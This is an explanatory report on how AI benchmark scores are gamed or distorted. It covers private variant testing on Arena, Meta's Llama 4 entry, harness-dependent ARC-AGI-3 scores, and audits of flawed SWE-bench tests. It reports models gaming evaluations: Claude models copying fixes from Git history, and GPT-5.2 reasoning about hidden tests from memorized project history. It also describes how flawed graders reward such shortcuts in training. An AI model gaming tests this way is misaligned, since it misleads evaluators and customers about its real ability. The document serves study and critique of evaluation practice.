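The comparison with employment has limits. Unlike an employer who sees the bonus doing harm, a benchmark's designer can't reduce the winner's reward, because it comes from investors, customers and the press. But customers who use a model notice some of the qualities that benchmarks miss and may pay for them, which gives the lab a reason to keep working on them.

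### Goodhart's law in four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished at least four ways this can happen, all of which can occur with a benchmark. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them.

In the **regressional** form, the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so whoever picks the highest score also selects for favourable error, as the lab did when it kept the best of 20 versions on Mendbench. *Embedded Agency* treats this form as the easiest to address because statistical methods can correct for the expected error.

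In the **extremal** case, the proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Among models scoring between 30% and 70% on Mendbench, higher scores may well mean better repairs. But if a few of the tests are faulty, a model can approach 100% only by passing those too.

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. Practice with MMLU's multiple-choice format is similar, since it can raise the score without adding much knowledge.

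In the **adversarial** case, someone manipulates the proxy. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who told an interviewer that the results for the company's 2025 Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The forms also have different remedies. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help against a lab that enters a different model for each test. Giving every model the same practice mainly addresses the causal form.

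The harm also depends on the size of the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If very large errors are common enough relative to very high values of the goal, the top scores can go with worse results. On a leaderboard, this could happen if a few heavily contaminated models gained much more from contamination than honest training could produce. The top model would then be more likely to be contaminated than to be unusually able.

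### What the leaderboard game leaves out

Chen and colleagues model a single round, while real labs release new models every few months. A lead that lasts only until a rival's next launch is worth less than a lasting one, so labs have less reason to spend on it. We also can't infer how much labs will spend from the lack of a stable outcome. Chen and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, which the Mendbench example makes plausible, but the theorem does not cover how spending changes over time.

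The assumption that labs know each other's abilities is also unrealistic. A lab preparing a launch can see its rivals' published scores but usually not the models they are about to release. Because the lab doesn't know exactly what score it has to beat, each bit of extra training for the test raises its chance of first place a little. Labs could then settle into a stable outcome in which each trains for the test because it expects the others to. The original game has no stable outcome that includes benchmaxxing. Noisy scores could have the same effect as uncertainty about rivals.

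The most important simplification is that ability is fixed. Training for the benchmark can raise a model's score but not its ability, so all of it is waste by definition. When a lab trains a model on thousands of real programming tasks, the model may learn some things that are useful elsewhere. An analysis of a game in which training could raise both score and ability would need to compare how much each kind of training raises the score for the same effort.

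### When ability is the cheapest route to a score

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks. Studying raises both, while each shortcut raises only one.

Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to both the test and homework marks, while an hour of either shortcut adds three points to only one of them. If only the test counts, cheating is the better use of time. If test and homework count equally, studying is better because it adds four points per hour in total and a shortcut adds three, even though a shortcut is the fastest way to raise either mark alone. In general, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can encourage a chosen use of effort only if the student cannot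 get better marks by moving that effort to unwanted activities.

For AI labs, this favours judging models on several benchmarks that need the same ability but have different shortcuts. To exploit the shortcuts, a lab would have to prepare separately for each format, while a real improvement in programming would help on all of them. Adding more tests in the same format helps much less, since a single shortcut can raise every score. Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn against relying on a secret scoring rule, because people can learn about it from its decisions. A rule that nobody can influence removes the reward for real improvement along with the reward for gaming. Tune-before-test avoids this problem if it works as intended, because a lab can still move up by making its model more capable.

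Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, build a game in which investment raises real capabilities. Each lab divides its investment among skills such as coding and mathematics, and labs differ in how well they turn investment into skill. A lab's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival's model in a direct comparison, minus its costs. A tiny improvement therefore brings a tiny gain, whereas in the leaderboard game it can move a lab up a whole rank. A stable outcome in which labs can keep investing exists if the returns from investment diminish quickly enough.

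In this game, labs with similar methods can end up with similar models, while labs with different strengths may specialise. The evaluator can influence which skills labs invest in by changing how much each one counts towards the ranking. Competition for rank would then change what models learn to do, but the effort would still have some use.

Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When a lab was ten points further behind the leader in a category, its new models improved there by 4.8 points more on average. A check suggested that noise in the ratings did not explain the whole pattern. The pattern is consistent with labs working on the skills in which rivals beat them, but it doesn't establish that the leaderboard caused them to do so. Votes also cannot show whether a lab improved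 its model's mathematics or learned what kind of answer voters like.

The leading models have also moved closer together on LM Arena, where the rating gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, usage became less concentrated among a few developers. The effective number of developers, which accounts for their shares of usage, was 2.7 times as high in August 2026 as in January 2025. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and it chooses the model automatically for some requests. If these trends hold more widely, closer scores make it easier to overtake a rival, but a wider spread of customers probably makes first place less valuable.

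## What leaderboard records show about private trials and chosen scores

On Chatbot Arena, a voting site later renamed LM Arena and now called Arena, a lab could test many unreleased versions of a model while the public saw a score for only one of them.

### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for one or calls a tie. Arena counts the vote only if the visitor cast it before learning the models' names.

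The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking players in games and sports. It gives every model one number, R, and assumes that the gap between two numbers determines how often each model wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings are equally likely to win a vote, and a model rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins about 64% of the time. The site calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Because it fits all the ratings together, it can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common.

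### Private trials before a release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of the site by a team that included researchers from Cohere, a company whose models compete there. The researchers collected a random sample of the site's battles from January to March 2025 and identified the anonymous models by asking each one who made it. They also used the leaderboard's published history and the prompts the site sent to Cohere.

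*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none. The counts are approximate because they relied on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Meta's total may also be unusually high because it was preparing a launch. But private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

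Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site privately sent an unreleased model's rating to its developer and then removed the model. The public saw ratings only for models that developers released. Singh and colleagues argue that this let developers choose their best result, and that only a few favoured companies knew they could do so.

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the claim that only a few companies had access, but a company that can afford to produce 27 variants still has an advantage. LMArena does not dispute that number in its reply.

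The top of the leaderboard sometimes changed faster than a lab can train a new model. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and a different Gemini version took first place the next day. Singh and colleagues infer that companies were testing several variants at once, which is the most likely explanation.

### What choosing the best of 27 does to a score

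Publishing the best of 27 variants inflates the rating through luck, as keeping the best of 20 versions did on Mendbench. Ratings here are noisy because the number of votes is limited. If all 27 variants are equally good, the highest rating will on average be 2.0 standard deviations above the true value.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap gives an idea of how large a standard deviation is. LMArena correctly replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap, but a lab that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

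The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 21 points too high. LMArena estimates a smaller bias, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, because more votes make each rating more precise. A model rated 11 points above its opponent should win 52% of the time, and one rated 21 points above should win 53%. Voters would hardly notice either difference, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

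Larger estimates are less reliable. One version of the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

Real variants also differ in quality. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. The best of 27 will then score, on average,

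2.0 × √(τ² + σ²)

points above the average variant. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With noise of 10 points, the formula gives these values:

| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The more the variants differ, the less luck contributes to the winning score and the better the chosen model really is at pleasing the site's voters. In a second trial, the researchers entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Noise alone would not usually produce a gap of 38 points, so part of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

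LMArena points out that new votes after the release drive the bias towards zero. Those votes do remove the effect of luck, but any real advantage the chosen model has over the other versions remains. LMArena considers that a benefit, because the site has helped a developer find its best model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thinks this reply misses the main problem. He argues that a company that can test dozens of models and publish only the highest score has a strong incentive to game the site, and that the public never learns how the other versions did.

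### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version in second place, but it was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers noticed Maverick performed worse elsewhere than on the Arena. The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it.

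The site also has a setting called style control, which is meant to discount the effect of an answer's length and formatting. The experimental version fell only from second place to fifth with this setting on, with a score of 1307. So either the two versions differed in more than length and formatting, or style control removes only part of what voters like about such answers. The fall to 32nd also looks larger than it was, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

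Meta had disclosed that the entry was an experimental chat version, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta had not told readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. When asked, Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and attributed the model's uneven quality to early problems in other companies' installations of it.

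LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. This agrees with LeCun's remark that the team used different models for different benchmarks. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in those involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

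The experimental Maverick was probably one of the 27 private variants, but nobody outside Meta and the site knows what the others scored. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of its score of 1417 came from choosing among variants and how much came from tuning one of them for chat.

### How the site changed its rules

LMArena announced within days that it would tighten its policies, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. In its reply to the audit, it promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Under a later version of LMArena's policy, any score based on pre-release votes is preliminary until enough new votes come in.

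Rules dated 30 April 2026 address what happened with Llama 4. Arena (2026) requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, or if the model is not public within two weeks of its score, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

These rules make it harder to advertise one model and release another, and new votes correct for lucky scores. But a lab's written promise that the two models are identical doesn't show how many others it tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules that would limit the number of variants per company and require every variant's score to be published permanently, so that readers could see how many attempts lay behind a high rank.

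### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Labs and evaluators can also get different scores from the same model by changing the harness. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number that people needed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's model on the same set of games.

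The 62.7% score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. During the game, the model writes notes, decides which to keep, and works from those later. The 99.9% score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When the record of the game gets too long, the harness condenses it, a step called compaction.

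The two results also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. At the lower "high" setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning set to "none", the adapter run still reached 96.7%. The best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

OpenAI had argued against the ordinary harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a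 sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that these settings give a fairer picture because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every company the same minimal interface, which allows a like-for-like comparison. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both results and labels each one.

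The adapter score is more useful to a customer who will use Astra in Codex. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a rival's model, because both models run in the same harness. A shared harness can still disadvantage some models more than others, since a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning.

Comparisons are misleading when they mix scores from different harnesses. After Astra's launch, many reports set its 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this without a caveat. Changing the harness for Astra accounts for 37 of the 92 points between those two figures. The other 55 are the difference between the two models under the Standard harness, so Astra was still a very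 large improvement.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, made the mistake easy to make. Its opening gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness. The announcement also quotes ARC Prize's statement that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. Both results come from the adapter.

### Whether the leaderboard changed training

A lab can switch harnesses or pick a lucky variant without changing how it trains its model, but the Arena also gives labs data they can train on. When a company runs its own model for the site, it receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% combined. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

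Old prompts help predict new ones. Of the December 2024 prompts the researchers examined, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To test how much such data could help, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. The rest was a mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and texts in several languages.

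They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU to see whether the benefit carried over to another benchmark.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
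| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112% is relative to the 23.5% win rate of the copy trained without Arena data. The absolute gain is 26.4 percentage points.

LMArena objects that the experiment involved no human voters and so supports no claim about the Arena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those on the site, but that correlation was measured across models in general and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the benefit was narrow, because practice at answering visitors' questions is unlikely to teach a model more facts. The researchers did not test whether the copies had become more helpful to people who use chatbots elsewhere.

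Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies use their Arena data to gain an advantage, but they did not observe any company doing so. Llama 4 comes closest to direct evidence. Meta promoted the release with the score of a version tuned for chat, which LMArena described as optimised for human preference, but gave the public a different version. The case is therefore much better evidence of selective reporting than of a change in what users received. The records show that labs tested the other private variants, but not what data went into them or why the labs made them. Any effect of Arena scores on labs' ordinary training has to be inferred from the value of a high rank and the data the labs received.

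## What audits of coding benchmarks found

Audits published in 2026 found that many of the automatic tests used in coding benchmarks reject correct work or pass incomplete work. These tests look more objective than the visitors' votes that Arena uses to rank models.

### How a SWE-bench task works

GitHub is a website where programmers develop software together. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a contributor responds with a code change called a pull request, which usually includes tests. SWE-bench takes its tasks from pairs of issues and pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

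The model doesn't have access to the tests. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass both before and after the original fix and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of its problems. Some problems were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests checked for something the issue didn't mention. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the reviewers expected 39% of these to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours.

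By February 2026 the record on the Verified set was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The 2023 score of 1.96% was on the original, unfiltered set, so removing bad problems may explain part of the rise since then.

### The February 2026 audit

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

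In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and required details that the issue never specified. One issue is a request for a diagram tool in the pylint project to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A working fix that uses another name fails with an import error.

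In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things the model had not been asked to do. For example, a pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues in one function. The benchmark's task description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three, so models often fixed the issue described and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven flawed problems fitted neither group.

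The 59.4% figure covers only problems that were difficult for a strong model, so it is a poor estimate of the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time. If the record holder passed none of the flawed problems, it solved about 97% of the other 418.

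Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems, or 25 to 50, contained errors. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites that estimate. OpenAI had an advantage in finding faulty tests because it could check the problems that a strong model kept failing.

The same approach misses tests that accept bad fixes. OpenAI's audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Few of these can have tests that reject correct fixes, but they could easily have tests that accept poor ones. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) checked for this by asking four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review fixes that had passed the tests. The reviews covered three projects and 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes.

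### Whether the models had seen the answers

The projects behind SWE-bench and their fixes are public. To find out whether models had learned the fixes, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the issue, the original fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details from them, and could change its approach after each reply. A judging model rated how much the replies revealed, and a second check looked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away.

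All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their fixes, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. When Gemini was given only a problem's identification number and asked for the text and the fix, it returned the new rule for checking usernames in the Django web framework, with the exact line numbers of the change. It could hardly have worked those out from the identification number.

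GPT-5.2 wrote the exact new condition from another Django fix. But its prompt contained most of the one-sentence issue, which describes the required behaviour, and the fix is only two lines long. A good programmer might have written the same lines without having seen the fix.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. OpenAI presents this as recall of the fix that the test asks for. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code and are in the files a model receives for the test. The quotation shows that Opus had learned Astropy's code, but is weak evidence that Opus had learned the fix.

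If a model can recite a fix, the fix was probably in its training data, either from the benchmark or from the project itself. This doesn't show that the lab included it on purpose, or that the model relies on memory when it takes the test. OpenAI also doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recite. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) describes a more useful comparison, in which Surge tested whether models recall benchmark material better than other text from the same projects. Nick Heiner works at Surge, which makes benchmarks and so has an interest in finding faults in other companies' benchmarks. He says that an Opus model given the start of a problem continues it word for word, but he gives no rates.

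### Scores above the expected limit

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1. It then wrote that it would include the setting, adding, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

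Those 31 problems make up 6.2 points on the Verified set, slightly more than the record had risen in six months. Earlier models may have passed some of them, so they don't account for the whole rise. But they show how a model could gain several points from having memorized what a project's developers did next. OpenAI reports more generally that models are more likely to succeed on problems that were in their training data, because they have information that the issue leaves out. It stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark and asked other labs to do the same.

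Anthropic continued to report scores, which soon passed 83.6%. The figures below come from its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview and its June report on Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
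| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the model failed an average of 22 or 23 of the 500 problems. Even if every failure was on one of the 82 flawed problems, it still passed at least 59 of those. It may have remembered the missing details or guessed them from the style of the project. The reviewers may also have wrongly judged some problems unsolvable.

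Anthropic tested whether memorization explained Mythos Preview's higher scores. A Claude model compared each fix with the original and estimated the probability that it had been memorized, and a simpler program looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any of the compared models showed signs of memorization, and scored the models again. At the main setting, which removed 8–15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead had been 13.1 points on the Verified set and 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, and adds that the model made similar gains on internal tests that aren't in any training data.

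This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a better programmer than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that the score itself is sound. A model that remembers only the name `get_annotation` can write the rest of the function, and the result may not look copied. Anthropic also acknowledges signs that Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder problems. In one case the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, puts the model about three months ahead of the general trend on SWE-Bench Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other tests, and names memorization as a possible reason for the difference.

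### SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that labs move to SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. According to Tessl, which sells AI programming tools, it has 1,865 tasks, divided into public, withheld and commercial sets. Labs usually report scores on the public set, which has 731 tasks. The tasks come from projects in four programming languages and tend to need larger changes across several files. OpenAI ran its contamination probe on the benchmark and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

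The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined the projects, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and together judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the audit may have missed flaws among them. The engineers also saw only tasks the filter had flagged, which may have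 made them more likely to find fault.

Most of the flaws cause correct work to fail. The tests may be too strict, or the instructions may omit a requirement or mislead the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

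Weak tests have the opposite effect, because they check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The agents named this as the main flaw in 4.1% of the tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Some flawed tasks can therefore lower a model's score while others raise it, and these errors need not cancel out. A model that failed all the broken tasks except those with weak tests would score at most about 75–77%, a few points below the record of 80.3%.

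### Looking up the answer

Models could also pass SWE-Bench Pro by finding the original fix. The benchmark supplied each project with its full Git history, a record of every change made to the project, which included the fix the model was meant to write. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the company Datacurve classed more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as cheating, because the model had looked up the fix in the history and pasted it into its answer.

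Datacurve also checked the tests. According to a news aggregator's summary, the tests in Datacurve's samples accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and nobody had independently reproduced these results. Datacurve had a reason to find fault because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. Still, OpenAI's audit also found that wrongful rejection was the more common error.

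The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, found the same weakness when it ran the benchmark. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents that searched the Git history or downloaded the repaired code from the internet. CAIS hid the history, blocked GitHub and ran the models in a shared harness. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. This suggests that copied fixes did not account for much of the reported score, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

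The CAIS results also show how much the harness affects the ranking. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in the shared harness, 54.7% in Codex and 57.7% in OpenAI's published figures. It leads Opus 4.6 by about four points in the labs' own figures but trails it by about six in the shared harness.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June because models had copied fixes from the project history. After it substituted DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Claude Code with the newer Fable 5 led with 77. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The index's setup probably contributed to that low score, since Anthropic's table lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on the same benchmark.

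### OpenAI's interest and the tests that followed

OpenAI audited benchmarks on which its own models compete. When it withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, Mythos 5 led GPT-5.5 there by more than 20 points, so OpenAI stood to gain if people stopped paying attention to the test. This is a reason to be careful about its choice of what to audit and when, but less of a reason to doubt the flaws it reported. OpenAI named the faulty problems in its main examples, so anyone can check them against the public tests. Its first audit also criticised a benchmark that OpenAI had created and reported contamination in OpenAI's own model. Datacurve and CAIS found related faults in SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its support.

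Labs have not settled on a single replacement. In June 2026 Anthropic still published both SWE-bench scores, alongside several newer tests. One of them, FrontierCode, has 150 tasks written by maintainers of the projects involved. It checks a model's work with hidden tests and a list of other requirements, such as writing adequate tests of its own. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro but 46.3% on FrontierCode's main set. FrontierSWE gives a model 20 hours for each of 17 large engineering problems and measures how well it does, for example by how much it speeds up a program, rather than marking each solution right or wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index* currently averages DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a set of questions about existing code, according to its methodology.

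### What training on such tasks would reward

The audits examined only benchmarks, but a lab can build training environments from public projects in the same way, using the developers' tests as the grader. OpenAI traces many of the benchmarks' flaws to this method. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests often depend on how that change was implemented. Training environments built this way are likely to have similar flaws unless the lab removes them.

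Under RLVR, a flawed test produces flawed rewards. Suppose a model attempts a task like the pylint one 100 times. Sixty attempts repair the fault, but only four of them use the name `get_annotation`. The grader rewards those four and treats the other 56 working repairs like the 40 that don't work. Training then reinforces the guessed name along with the repair. If no attempt had used that name, the model would have had no rewarded attempts to learn from. The most harmful tasks may therefore be those where the model sometimes guesses correctly, rather than those it can never pass.

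What the model learns depends on the flaw. Narrow tests reward it for guessing or remembering the developers' choices. Wide tests reward it for making changes nobody asked for, and weak tests reward it for stopping before the job is finished. If the project history is available, looking up the answer there may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

Some of this guessing is useful. A programmer who joins a project is expected to follow its naming habits, and a model that learns to do so will write code that fits in better. OpenAI's reviewers allowed for this by not counting a task as underspecified if the model could reasonably infer the missing detail from nearby code. They objected to requirements that careful reading would not reveal, and practice at guessing those teaches a model little that a customer would want.

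Heiner points out that a lab may not know which tasks are broken until its model has solved most of the others, and that training keeps rewarding and penalizing the model on the broken ones in the meantime. A lab that uses SWE-bench Verified only to choose between versions of a model has the same problem. If OpenAI's reviewers are right, a model that solved every sound problem and no others would score at most 83.6%, so when two versions both score above 90%, the lab may well be choosing the one that is better at passing flawed tests.

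## How fast benchmarks saturate and whether the gains hold on hidden tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. SWE-bench Verified is close to that point, and Artificial Analysis has replaced several other saturated tests in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. In January 2026 it replaced AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best models had reached about 97% on AIME 2025 and about 90% on MMLU-Pro, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond for the same reason.

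### Three tests that were meant to be hard

FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam were designed to be tests that the models of the time would mostly fail. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, with the hardest in Tier 4. In ARC-AGI-2, from ARC Prize, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Humanity's Last Exam comes from CAIS and Scale AI.

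| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Change in the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 50 problems, later 43 after corrections |
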